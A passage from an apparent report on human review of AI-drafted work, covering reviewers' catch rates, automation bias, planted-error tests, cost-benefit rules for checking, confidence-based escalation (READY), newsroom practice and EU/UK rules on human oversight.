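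The argument is strongest for summaries. Suppose an officer needs an hour to read a 60-page case file and ten minutes to summarise it. If an AI writes the summary, she still has to read the whole file to find out whether the summary omits something important, such as a threat on page 43. With a full check, the AI saves her at most ten of the 70 minutes, and she can save the hour of reading only by trusting the summary.

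For many other tasks, checking is easier than doing. The housing officer can look up a tenant's balance in seconds and compare it with the draft, which still saves her from writing the letter herself. A doctor who dictates her notes can also check them easily, because she knows what she said. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that review of notes made by speech recognition reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also warns that omissions are harder to find, because nothing on the page shows that something is missing.

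A quick check can miss errors it wasn't designed to find. A computer can run software tests in moments, but Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study in which code that passed its tests was often still unfit for use. Similarly, checking that the balance in a letter is correct doesn't show whether the letter answered the tenant's question.

Measured time savings from AI-drafted replies to patients' messages are small or negative. A study of 146,000 conversations at a rural American health system found that editing an AI draft can take a doctor longer than writing the reply from scratch (Dartmouth, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026). The drafts often contained errors and unnecessary detail or failed to ask a needed follow-up question (C4TBH, *AI-drafted patient portal messages increase physician editing time*). Research at New York University found a saving of about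 20 seconds per reply, or 7% (TechTarget, *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*). Neither result shows how well the doctors checked the drafts, and the results of Biro's simulation suggest that some of any time saved comes from checking less.

Relins and Birks are therefore right about work in which the answer is scattered through material the reviewer hasn't read, but they mistakenly treat it as the general case. An office can find out which kind of work it has by timing officers writing ten letters unaided and then fully checking ten of the tool's drafts. If the full check takes longer, the tool can save time only when officers skip part of the check.

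### When output exceeds reviewers' capacity

Even an easy check takes some time, and an AI can produce drafts faster than people can read them. Naito puts the limit in a short formula:

V × L ≤ C,

where V is the number of outputs in a period, L the time that a proper review of one takes, and C the reviewers' available time. Three housing officers with six hours a day each have 1,080 minutes. If a proper review takes four minutes, they can handle 270 letters. At 400 letters, either 130 go out unreviewed or each gets 2.7 minutes.

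Suppose that 5% of drafts are wrong and that the shorter review lowers the catch rate from 62% to 45%. Both catch rates are assumptions.

| Per day | 270 letters | 400 letters |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per review | 4 | 2.7 |
| Wrong drafts | 13.5 | 20 |
| Caught by reviewers | about 8 | 9 |
| Sent to tenants | about 5 | 11 |

The number of wrong letters reaching tenants has more than doubled, but the manager sees only the errors that officers catch, and that number has barely changed. Naito points out that institutions respond to the errors they observe, so nothing in the office's own figures would prompt anyone to act.

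Some institutions already face this problem. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's number, and the trade press linked the increase to AI-assisted drafting. Naito cites an estimate that about one in 20 papers that passed peer review at two leading computer science conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that an AI had probably invented.

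If the reviewing load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. Naito therefore prefers to limit what enters review, but concedes that this too only delays the overload. Naito's argument is about institutions that must accept whatever outsiders submit. A housing office can limit its reviewing load more easily, because it decides how many drafts its own tool produces. It can start by not producing drafts that nobody needs. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) describes a New York health system whose AI drafted a reply to every patient message, although 80% of the messages got no reply. The drafts for those messages only added to what staff had to look through.

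If the load is still too high, the office has to choose between checking every letter quickly and checking only some of them carefully. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a framework for AI in software security, predicts that at high volume, carefully checking a sample catches more errors than approving every item, at least where people have set limits on what the AI may do. This prediction still needs to be tested by experiment. Reviewers will also catch no errors in the 130 letters that nobody opens, so any sample should leave out only letters whose errors the office could correct later.

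### A test with planted errors

The most direct way to measure a catch rate is to put known errors into drafts and count how many the reviewers correct. The housing office could plant 50 such errors over a few weeks.

The planted errors should resemble those the AI makes, such as a balance from the wrong month, a misread tenancy date or a tenant's question left unanswered. They should also occur in roughly the same mix, because catch rates differ greatly by type of error. Most of the evidence on this comes from tests of AI reviewers on scientific papers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found that most of the systems caught more errors as the errors became more blatant. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and every system missed seven of them, all omissions.

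Officers should know that the office runs such tests, but not which drafts contain the planted errors. These errors should be as rare among ordinary drafts as real ones, or officers will be more alert than usual. Someone outside the review has to stop every planted draft before it reaches a tenant. That person counts an error as caught only if the officer corrected it, even if the officer changed something else in the draft, such as the greeting. The same person should also check a sample of the correct drafts to see how many the officers made worse.

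Suppose the officers correct 31 of the 50 errors. The catch rate is 31 ÷ 50 = 62%. Its standard error is

√(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.069,

and 1.96 standard errors either side give a 95% interval from about 49% to 75%. The officers may be missing half of all errors or only a quarter. With 200 planted errors and the same catch rate, the interval would shrink to between 55% and 69%.

Fifty errors are also too few to show whether a remedy has worked. If the officers catch 37 of 50 after a training course, the rate has risen by 12 percentage points, but the interval for the change runs from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 30. The office would need about 230 errors in each round to have a good chance of detecting a real 12-point gain. The formula also treats every error as an independent trial. If five officers reviewed ten errors each and one officer was much less attentive than the others, the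 true uncertainty is larger. Ten errors per officer are also far too few to rank the officers.

The overall figure can hide a serious weakness. If the 31 catches were 24 of the 25 wrong sums and only 7 of the 25 omissions, the office's reviewers would be good at checking arithmetic but would miss most omissions.

Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), another test of AI reviewers, found that all the systems did worse on real mistakes than on planted contradictions. Ghanem proposes a ratio that an office can use to check for this:

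ρ = share of the AI's own errors that reviewers miss ÷ share of independently planted errors that they miss.

Suppose a specialist carefully checks a random set of the AI's original drafts and finds 40 real errors, 23 of which the officers had missed. The miss rate is 57.5%, compared with 38% for the planted errors, so the ratio ρ is about 1.5. The office should then plan on a catch rate closer to 43% than 62%. A ratio well above 1 suggests that the AI's own errors are unusually convincing or that the planted ones were too crude.

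### Override rates, review times and judgements made first

Planting errors takes effort, and an office can learn a good deal from figures it already has. One is the override rate, the share of drafts whose substance reviewers change, though it means little without the error rate. In Utah, physicians objected to 9% of the AI's renewals. If 9% were wrong, the physicians may have caught every error, but if 20% were wrong, they caught less than half.

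The comparison therefore needs a measured error rate. Suppose a specialist checks 300 drafts before review and finds 15 wrong, or 5%, while officers change the substance of only 2% of drafts. Then

catch rate ≤ 2% ÷ 5% = 40%.

This catch rate is an upper limit, because reviewers may have changed some drafts that were right. If half of the changes were to correct drafts, the catch rate is 20%. Ghanem observes that a reviewer who never overrules a machine known to make errors isn't reviewing, regardless of the official procedure.

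*Review times* can show that a check did not happen. Reading a 250-word letter takes about a minute, and opening the rent account takes a little longer. If the median review lasts 20 seconds, most letters went out without being properly compared with the account. A long review proves much less, since the officer may have been doing something else. Mitchell and colleagues recommend watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and for complicated cases that take no longer than simple ones. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which employers can misuse to judge performance. Once officers know that their reviews are timed, they can leave letters open on the screen to make the reviews look longer.

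*Judgement first* means that the officer records her own answer before she sees the AI's. For a rent letter, she would enter the balance from the account before the system showed her the draft. The AI's answer then can't anchor her first answer, and the records show how often she is right unaided and how often she gives up a correct answer because the AI's is different. This takes extra time, so it suits a random sample or the most serious cases better than every letter. For a long summary, she would have to do the whole job herself first, which is the difficulty that Relins and Birks describe.

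### Which remedies raise the catch rate

Telling people about automation bias isn't enough to protect them from it. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a trial in which 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, diagnosed six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Doctors given ChatGPT advice with planted errors scored significantly lower than those given error-free advice. Every participant had taken the training, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

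Warnings about the particular case seem to work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 doctors trained in using AI. They worked on six cases, and ChatGPT's advice contained serious errors in three of them. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with a score averaged from three other models. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors' (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the best evidence for any single remedy here, although the trial measured reasoning scores rather than the share of errors caught, and it can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure. A green light on a wrong answer could also make doctors more likely to accept it.

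The evidence on explanations is mixed. They made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, but were associated with larger gains over people working alone in the 2026 one. Berger and colleagues may have found the reason. In studies that gave explanations but no feedback on whether people had been right, people and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (g = +0.30, though the interval includes zero). None of the studies experimentally varied the feedback, so other differences between them may explain the result. But feedback takes little extra work for an office that already plants errors, because it can show officers the ones they missed on the same day.

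Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert. Ghanem cites earlier research in which experts lost vigilance when automation was constantly reliable and recovered it when reliability varied. The same paper cites experiments in which asking people for their own judgement before showing them the machine's answer reduced over-reliance. Mitchell and colleagues note that users may dislike such designs, so few are likely to use them if an office makes them optional.

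A second checker helps most if it misses different errors. Two reviewers who each catch 62% would together catch

1 − 0.38² ≈ 86%

if their misses were independent, and fewer if the same errors fool both. AI can be the second checker. Litvak's best system caught 71 of the 100 planted errors, and all the systems together caught 93. Litvak didn't count false alarms, which cost reviewers time. *To Err Is Human* (2025) did so for an AI checker of research papers. It found 60% of 90 planted mistakes, and when people examined 316 problems it had flagged in real papers, 263 were genuine. About one flag in six was therefore a false alarm, which an office could probably live with. These systems read scientific papers, and an office would have to test its own checker on its own letters.

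The most promising change for the housing office is to give its officers less to check. Software can compare the balance, dates and name in every draft with the records, and its accuracy doesn't drop after two hundred letters. The officers can then use their four minutes to check whether the letter answers what the tenant asked, where they missed 18 of 25 errors in the example. This fits the 2026 finding that results are better when people and AI do different parts of a task. The office should then plant a new set of errors, mostly omissions, because officers who know that software has checked the sums may start to trust the rest of the letter.

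## Calculating whether a review is worth its cost

Once an organisation has measured its tool's error rate and its reviewers' catch rate, it can estimate what a check saves. A check prevents harm only if the output is wrong and the reviewer notices. Over many outputs, it therefore pays when

error rate × catch rate × harm per error > cost of one check.

Suppose a US company uses AI to draft replies to customers and contracts with suppliers. In both cases, 3% of drafts contain a serious error, and reviewers catch 60% of those. A wrong reply costs the company $15 on average, mostly in refunds and repeat calls, and checking a reply takes an employee three minutes, which costs $1.50. A wrong contract costs $5,000, and having a lawyer review a contract costs $40.

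| | Support reply | Contract | Contract, with a 20% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from one error | $15 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Saved per check | 0.03 × 0.60 × $15 = $0.27 | 0.03 × 0.60 × $5,000 = $90 | 0.03 × 0.20 × $5,000 = $30 |
| Cost per check | $1.50 | $40 | $40 |
| Net result | −$1.23 | +$50 | −$10 |

At these prices, checking the replies costs more than it saves. Even a reviewer who caught every error would save only $0.45 per reply. At a 60% catch rate, an error would have to cost more than $83 for checking to be worthwhile.

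The contract check pays as long as the lawyers catch more than

$40 ÷ (0.03 × $5,000) ≈ 27%

of the errors. The doctors who reviewed faulty replies to patients caught about a third, which is not far above that. A company that has never measured its catch rate can't tell whether its contract review earns $50 a time or loses $10.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives the rule in a form that needs no separate catch rate. Review has the lower expected cost when

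q < 1 − r − c ÷ L,

where q is the chance that the AI's output is right, r the chance that it is wrong after review, c the cost of the review and L the loss from an error. For the contracts, q is 97% and c ÷ L is 0.8%, so review pays if fewer than 2.2% of contracts are still wrong afterwards. A company can measure r by having a specialist recheck a sample of approved contracts. The result also includes any errors that the reviewers introduced.

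### Correction, wrong changes and delay

The basic rule leaves out several costs. Someone has to correct the errors that reviewers find, reviewers sometimes introduce errors into correct drafts, and review and correction delay the contract. Suppose a correction costs $200, reviewers introduce errors into 0.5% of the correct contracts, each of those contracts does the usual $5,000 of harm, and the delay costs $10 per contract.

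| Per contract | |
|---|---|
| Harm prevented | +$90.00 |
| Corrections: 0.03 × 0.60 × $200 | −$3.60 |
| Wrong changes: 0.97 × 0.005 × $5,000 | −$24.25 |
| Delay | −$10.00 |
| The check itself | −$40.00 |
| Net saving | +$12.15 |

The saving has shrunk from $50 to about $12, mostly because of the wrong changes. Out of 1,000 contracts, the lawyers fix 18 and spoil about five. If they spoiled 1% of the correct drafts instead of 0.5%, the company would lose about $12 on every contract it reviewed. Wrong changes matter this much because 97% of the drafts they review are already correct.

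A flat $10 for delay is a simplification. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer with a queue of cases, where each minute spent on one draft delays all the cases behind it. It assumes that the first minutes of a review catch the easiest errors and later minutes catch fewer. On these assumptions, a check is worth starting only if the chance of an error, multiplied by the share of that risk that a minute of checking removes and by the harm the error would cause, exceeds the full cost of the minute, including the delay to other cases. The same draft may therefore be worth checking on a quiet afternoon but not at the end of the month, when the queue is longer. Checking also lengthens the queue, which makes the next check more expensive, so a company that estimates its delay costs in a quiet week will underestimate them.

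Reviewers can also spend time on a real error and still fail to correct it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews in the US food-benefit programme, in which an AI flagged suspicious cases. When people reviewed only flagged cases and corrected 60% of the real errors among them, 17 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors; when they corrected all of them, 21 did. Raising the share of detectable errors that the AI caught from 60% to 100% had the same effect.

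### Checking only part of an output

A company can choose a partial check instead of a full check or none. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a reviewer of AI drafts. In the test, each fact lookup counted as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. A full check took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so it was better than no check when more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong (27 ÷ 600 minutes).

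The reviewer caught 32% of planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. From these figures one can work out the average number of minutes that each kind of check saves per draft, after subtracting the time it takes:

| Share of drafts that are wrong | One lookup | Three lookups | Nine lookups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | +0.8 | −3.2 | −15.0 |
| 5% | +6.6 | +5.4 | +3.0 |
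| 10% | +16.2 | +19.8 | +33.0 |

At a 2% error rate, only the single lookup is worth its cost. At 5%, the full check is too, but the single lookup still saves more than twice as much. The single lookup does well because the reviewer picked the faulty line about twice as often as random guessing would. The catch rates are rough because each is based on only 25 faulty drafts. A human reviewer may also be better or worse at guessing where to look.

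The same reasoning might make a check on support replies worthwhile. A 15-second look at the refund amount costs about 13 cents, so it would be worth the money if it caught more than 28% of the errors.

### Where averages mislead

The error rate and the harm must refer to the same errors. *One note in three* (2026) examined three products that write medical notes from recorded consultations. The share of notes with a fault ranged from 28% to 97%, depending only on how strict a standard the reviewers applied. The 97% presumably includes many trivial faults, so a hospital that multiplied it by the harm from a serious mistake would conclude that almost any check was worthwhile.

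The catch rate also has to be the rate for the errors that cause the harm. If the lawyers caught 60% of all errors but only 20% of the expensive ones, such as missing liability clauses, the contract check would lose money. It is safer to do the multiplication separately for each type of error and add up the results.

An average of $5,000 per error could mean that every wrong contract costs about that much, or that 99 in 100 do no harm and the hundredth costs $500,000. In the second case, a company with 1,000 contracts a year would expect a $500,000 loss roughly once in three years, and about three years out of four would have none. In those years, a manager who looked only at the accounts would see $40,000 spent on review and no losses for it to have prevented. The rule gives the same answer in both cases, provided the lawyers catch both kinds of error equally well. But a small company might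 not survive a $500,000 loss, so it could sensibly pay for a check that loses money on average, much as it pays for fire insurance.

The $15 at stake in a support reply is the company's own loss. If a wrong reply also makes the customer miss a deadline and lose $100, the total harm is $115, and a check prevents $2.07 of it on average. That is more than the $1.50 the check costs, but the company still loses $1.23 on each check, so it won't check if it counts only its own costs. A public office has no good reason to leave out harm to the people it serves. For some kinds of work, the law requires a person to check regardless of the calculation.

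The reviewer has different incentives, because she makes the effort of checking but someone else suffers if she misses an error. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that when that harm feels remote, skimming becomes the rational choice even for someone who means to be careful. A company can therefore pay $40 for a check it judged worthwhile and get only a skim. The same work cites studies in which people engaged more with checking when it took less effort or when they could see the consequences of an error more clearly.

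*Mixed cases.* An error rate of 3% can hide large differences. Suppose one support reply in ten concerns a disputed refund, and 20% of those are wrong, compared with about 1% of the rest. Checking a disputed-refund reply saves

0.20 × 0.60 × $15 = $1.80,

which is more than the check costs. The company should check those replies and leave the other nine tenths alone.

### Choosing which cases to review

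Few companies know in advance which cases are risky, but they can use the AI's stated confidence, or another escalation signal, to pick them out. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) set out a procedure for deciding how many cases to send to a person. They work mainly at Scale AI, an American AI company, which released the framework in September 2026. READY stands for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment.

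The AI first does every case. The company sends those with a stated confidence below a threshold to a reviewer and accepts the rest. The share of cases that end up right is then

reliability = A × a + (1 − A) × h,

where A is the share accepted without review, a the share of those that are right, and h the share of reviewed cases that are right after the review. The cost per case is

cost = m + (1 − A) × p,

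where m is the cost of running the AI and p the cost of one review. A higher threshold sends more cases to people. This costs more, and it usually raises reliability if the reviewers are better than the AI. The company sets a target for reliability and looks for the cheapest threshold that meets it.

The company chooses the threshold using cases whose right answers it already knows. The AI needs to run only once, because the company can apply any number of thresholds to the saved answers. But the threshold that performs best will have done so partly by luck, so the company fixes it and tests it on a second set of cases that it didn't use to make the choice. The arrangement qualifies only if the lower 95% confidence bound for its reliability on the second set meets the target. If it fails, the company can't adjust the threshold and retest on the same cases, because it would then be using them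 to choose the threshold.

READY differs from the cost rule in that the company doesn't have to put a price on harm. The price of this convenience is that READY can't show whether the reliability target is worth meeting. A company that can price an error has a more direct method. For the contracts, it would review any draft whose chance of being wrong exceeded

$40 ÷ (0.60 × $5,000) ≈ 1.3%,

but for this, unlike for READY, it needs confidence figures that it can convert into real probabilities.

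The reliability formula also treats all failures alike. For work where some failures are much worse than others, READY allows a second limit, on the average loss in the worst 1% of cases. In both versions of the contract example, the average loss without review is $150 per contract, but the average in the worst 1% is $5,000 if every error costs the same and $15,000 if one error in 100 costs $500,000. Estimating this second average takes a lot of data, because the worst 1% of a 375-case test set is fewer than four cases. Chatrath and colleagues recommend reporting insufficient evidence when the sample is too small.

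### The clinical-audit study

Chatrath and colleagues tried the procedure on 16 AI systems, each of which answered the same 750 questions about patients' records. One question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The system had to find the evidence, apply the clinical standard and answer yes, no, or one of two kinds of "indeterminate". The researchers used half the cases to choose the thresholds and the other half to test them, and the target was 76% correct.

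Two of the systems had almost the same accuracy on the first half but needed quite different amounts of review on the second:

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Right without review, first half | 72.5% | 72.8% |
| Sent to review, second half | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| Estimated right after review | 85.6% | 82.8% |
| Lower 95% bound | 82.6% | 79.7% |
| Minimum reviewer success | 67.7% | 80.5% |

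For Sonnet 5, the reliability formula gives

0.704 × 0.837 + 0.296 × 0.90 ≈ 0.856.

If a review cost $40, the difference in review rates would cost $3.84 per case, or $38,400 over 10,000 cases. An ordinary ranking by accuracy would have put GPT-5.4 slightly ahead.

Sonnet 5 needed less review than GPT-5.4 because its confidence better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher confidence about 68% of the time for Sonnet 5 and 60% for GPT-5.4. Neither result is impressive, since chance would give 50%.

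Both systems overshot the target widely, partly because Chatrath and colleagues chose thresholds that reached 81% on the first half, five points above the target, to allow for chance in the selection. Across systems and targets, 95% of the thresholds they tried passed on the second half with this margin, but only 46% passed without it. Systems also overshoot when they use few different confidence figures. Gemini 3.1 Pro used just five, and it met the requirement only if everything was reviewed. Qwen 3.7 Plus was as accurate as MiniMax M3 and ranked its answers better, but it needed review in 61.9% of cases, against 33.9% for MiniMax M3, because its nearest usable threshold went well past the target. Comparisons at a single target are therefore rather noisy, including the headline one between Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4. Judging by the paper's breakdown of the second half, Sonnet 5 was right without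 review in about 75% of those cases and GPT-5.4 in about 69%.

The largest uncertainty is how well reviewers would perform, because the study had none. It assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end up right, so no amount of review could raise the overall share of correct cases above 90%. If the figure is 80%, the share of cases needing review rises to 41.6% for Sonnet 5 and 68.8% for GPT-5.4. The minimum reviewer success in the table is the lowest value at which the chosen threshold would still have passed.

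These percentages include cases the AI had already got right, so they are not catch rates. Based on the paper's breakdown, such cases made up about 55% of those each system sent to review. To reach 90%, reviewers would have had to correct nearly four in five of the wrong answers without spoiling any right ones. To reach the minimum, they would have had to correct about 28% for Sonnet 5 and 56% for GPT-5.4. The doctors who caught a third of the faulty messages were doing a different task, but their catch rate would be enough to reach the minimum for Sonnet 5 and not for GPT-5.4.

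Scale AI sells training data, evaluations and AI systems to other companies, so it has an interest in persuading them that an agent needs this sort of testing. The paper does include results unfavourable to its method. A cruder rule, which also sent every "indeterminate" answer to a person, needed slightly less review on average than the confidence threshold alone (48.9% against 53.0%). Newer models have since replaced both systems in the table, so the procedure will stay useful for longer than the scores. A hospital would want a much higher target than 76%, which allows nearly one audit in four to be wrong.

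### Checking and writing times in Norwegian newsrooms

Every calculation so far has taken the cost of a check as known, but organisations rarely measure it. Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, asked three Norwegian news organisations what their checks cost, and none had a measured figure. One could offer estimates. At Bergens Tidende, a regional daily, reporters write their own stories and an AI then writes a short version of each. The paper's development editor put the times as follows:

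| Task | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Reporter checks the AI's short version | A few seconds to 2 minutes |
| Editor checks it as well | 1 to 2 minutes |
| Reporter writes the short version by hand | 3 to 5 minutes |

The reporter's check is quicker than writing. It is less certain that the newsroom as a whole saves time, because the two checks can take four minutes, while a fast reporter can write the text in three. If the editor would have read a version the reporter wrote anyway, her check adds no extra time. The editor also guessed that one short version in ten needs a fix, usually for clumsy grammar or a missed main point. Even rewriting all of those from scratch would add only half a minute per story on average. The paper publishes 15 to 20 stories of its own a day, so saving two minutes on each would save at most 40 minutes a day.

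These figures compare checked AI work with work done by hand, whereas the cost rule compares checking with not checking. A company needs both comparisons. The $40 contract check prevents $90 of harm, but if the lawyer could write an equally good contract herself for $35, the company would do better without the AI.

Norway's largest newspaper, VG, runs its cheapest check first. One model suggests headlines and search terms for about 200 new articles a day, and a second model checks the suggestions. In October 2026 the second model rejected about one in six attempts across the newsrooms that use the system. A journalist then checks the rest, and in some newsrooms an editor does too.

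Each cheap check reduces how much the next one can save. If software removed 60% of the errors in the contracts before the lawyer saw them, the error rate would fall from 3% to 1.2%. Her $40 check would then prevent only $36 of harm, and the company could drop it, provided the software caught expensive errors as often as cheap ones.

Fjell-Ljom, a small local newspaper, has also automated some checks. In *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen*, Vold (2026) describes a model that repeatedly added quotations when asked to summarise meeting minutes that contained none. Adding a step in which the model checks the quotations in its own answer reduced the problem. The newspaper uses fixed rules instead of generative AI wherever they can do the job, and people make the final decision where a task needs journalistic judgement or an error would do serious damage. Vold acknowledges that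 the newspaper can't measure the improvement because it has no systematic tests to rerun when a model or prompt changes.

Trattner discloses that Bergens Tidende and Schibsted Media, which owns VG, help fund the research centre Trattner directs, and that a grant application with Fjell-Ljom is in preparation. The estimates also come from the people responsible for the systems.

### Why a checker who knows the material is cheap

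A reporter who has just written a story already knows what its short version should say, just as a doctor checking notes she dictated knows what they should say. A colleague would have to read the story first, which could easily take longer than writing the short version.

Knowledge of the material probably raises the catch rate too, especially for omissions. The reporter would notice at once if the summary lacked her main point, but a stranger could easily miss the omission. Trattner can't separate this effect from another possible explanation, which is that the AI makes few errors when summarising one finished story because the task is narrow. The development editor at Bergens Tidende "almost never" sees hallucinations, but a member of Schibsted's AI team, speaking about AI content in general, called them "surprisingly common".

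Whether a review is worth its cost can depend on who does it. If the lawyer who negotiated the contract can check it for $40, the company gains $50. If a colleague who must first read the correspondence charges $150, the company loses $60, unless the colleague catches far more errors. Likewise, the housing office should send a draft letter to the officer who handles that tenant's case, even if someone else has a shorter queue.

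*The Checking Problem* (2026), a paper about regulated firms, judges whether a tool is worth having mainly by comparing the cost of checking work with the cost of producing it. A tool that copies dates and amounts out of documents is worth having even if a person checks everything, because each check takes only a glance at the source. In work that depends heavily on judgement, checking costs nearly as much as deciding, so the tool isn't worth having. The paper advises buyers to ask vendors whether the tool can detect its own errors and whether a reader can trace its citations. Both reduce the cost of checking, but an accuracy figure doesn't measure either.

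### Surveys of time lost to correcting AI work

Office workers report much heavier losses than the Norwegian reporters. Workday (2026), which sells personnel and finance software with AI features, announced that nearly 40% of the time saved with AI is spent on rework, including correcting errors and verifying outputs. The full report, *Beyond Productivity*, gives the figure as 37%, based on a survey of 3,200 AI users at large companies, half of them directors or above.

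The 37% is calculated oddly, from respondents' estimates of how much time AI saved them on their own tasks and how long they spent fixing poor AI outputs from others. It is therefore weak evidence of how long people spend checking their own AI drafts. But it fits the point about knowledge of the material, because people who receive a colleague's AI-written report usually have to work out what it should have said. Trattner cites a survey by BetterUp and Stanford researchers in which 1,150 US employees reported spending nearly two hours dealing with each piece of polished but useless AI work.

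Other surveys did ask about checking:

| Survey | Hours saved per week | Hours spent checking and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 workers in the US, UK and Australia | About 11 | More than 6 |
| 400 executives in the US and UK | 4.6 | About 4.3 |
| 1,000 desk workers in the US and UK | 3.6 | About 3.8 |

The first row comes from Glean, which sells AI search for workplaces. Allwork.Space's *AI Botsitting Cuts Worker Productivity Gains By More Than Half* (2026) gives the hours, which include rerunning prompts, and Lagonsin's *AI saves workers 11 hours, but botsitting eats gains* (2026) gives the sample. The other two rows come from a single survey, which Slashdot's *AI's Productivity Boost?* (2026) summarises. On those figures, executives gain 16 minutes a week and desk workers lose 14. TechRadar's *How much time is AI really saving your workers?*, apparently about the same survey, reports the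 desk workers' loss as a gain, with net savings of 14 to 16 minutes for both groups.

Independent surveys are less alarming. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a survey of 1,106 employed adults, recruited at random by postal address. Respondents used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, and heavily reworked or redid only 5%. About one in six tasks done with AI took longer than before. Light editing doesn't show that the outputs were right, though, because people who never check them also edit very little.

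The estimates of time saved vary even more. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 25% of recent users put the saving at less than an hour and 31% at one to two hours, compared with Glean's average of 11 hours. People are also poor judges of how much time AI saves them. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that participants in its early 2025 study overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. With an error of that size, someone who believes AI made a task 20% faster may have been 20% slower.

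The difference between two unreliable estimates is even less reliable, so where the calculation gives a net gain of 16 minutes or a loss of 14, the true figure could easily be a gain or loss of several hours. None of these surveys can supply the checking time that the rule needs. The company with the support replies would learn more by timing 50 of its own checks and recording who did each one and whether that person already knew the customer's case.

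## Work in which a person must check or decide

A review can fail the cost test and still be necessary. Five features of a task suggest that a person should check the AI's output or make the decision herself. In the housing office they might look like this:

| Feature | Example | Would a more accurate model remove the need? |
|---|---|---|
| Severe or irreversible harm | A notice to evict a family | Only if the office could show that errors were extremely rare |
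| No reliable automatic check | A summary of a 60-page case file | Yes, once the measured error rate was low enough |
| Facts the model cannot see | A tenant's health has worsened since she filled in the form | No, because the missing fact would still be missing |
| A decision about someone's rights | Refusing a disabled tenant priority for a ground-floor flat | No |
| A professional who answers for the result | A solicitor's claim in an eviction case | No |

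The cost rule is hardest to apply to severe harm, because the office rarely has enough data. Even if the office tests 300 eviction notices and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be close to 1%. One wrongful eviction in every 100 would be intolerable, and an apology can't undo it. Some actions by AI agents can't be undone either, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

When a model lacks a fact, a reviewer helps only if they know it or find it out. In Utah's prescription pilot, a physician who saw the same incomplete pharmacy record as the AI could make the same mistake.

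### Catching errors and answering for them

A person is needed where the harm could be severe, or where checks or facts are missing, because the AI's output may be wrong. Better models, software or records can reduce that need, and the office can measure by how much. A decision about someone's rights needs a person even if the AI is right. A tenant who is refused a flat, for example, should be able to put her case to someone who can change the decision and be held responsible for it.

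Nobody can discipline an AI, vote it out or suspend its licence, and the law in many places gives people a right to human review. These are grounds for having a person hear an appeal, even though a second AI might give better reasons than a tired officer and reverse more mistakes. The choice is about who should hold power over people, so legislators can change it, but a higher benchmark score doesn't settle it. The Australian Department of Finance's rule that people make the final decisions reflects the same choice.

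The two purposes can need different arrangements. To catch errors, the office can use software or check a sample. To answer for decisions, it needs a named person and a working appeals process, but that person doesn't always have to read every output first. The office could send 5,000 rent letters without reviewing them first and still have an officer who hears disputes about them. Some professional rules require both, as two American lawyers learned in 2026.

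### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Some are safety parts of regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Others are high-risk because of how they are used, under Annex III. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples of these uses. Deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits is another.

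Article 14 mainly requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. The article requires a human check of each output only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

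Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell staff before using it on them at work. A deployer could meet these duties without having anyone approve each output in advance, provided that its overseers can intervene in practice.

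These duties do not apply yet. Those for Annex III uses were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in Annex I products to 2 August 2028. The technical standards and the national bodies meant to assess compliance were both late. Systems already in use on those dates come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

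### Automated decisions under EU and UK data protection law

Until then, the main general rule in the EU is Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

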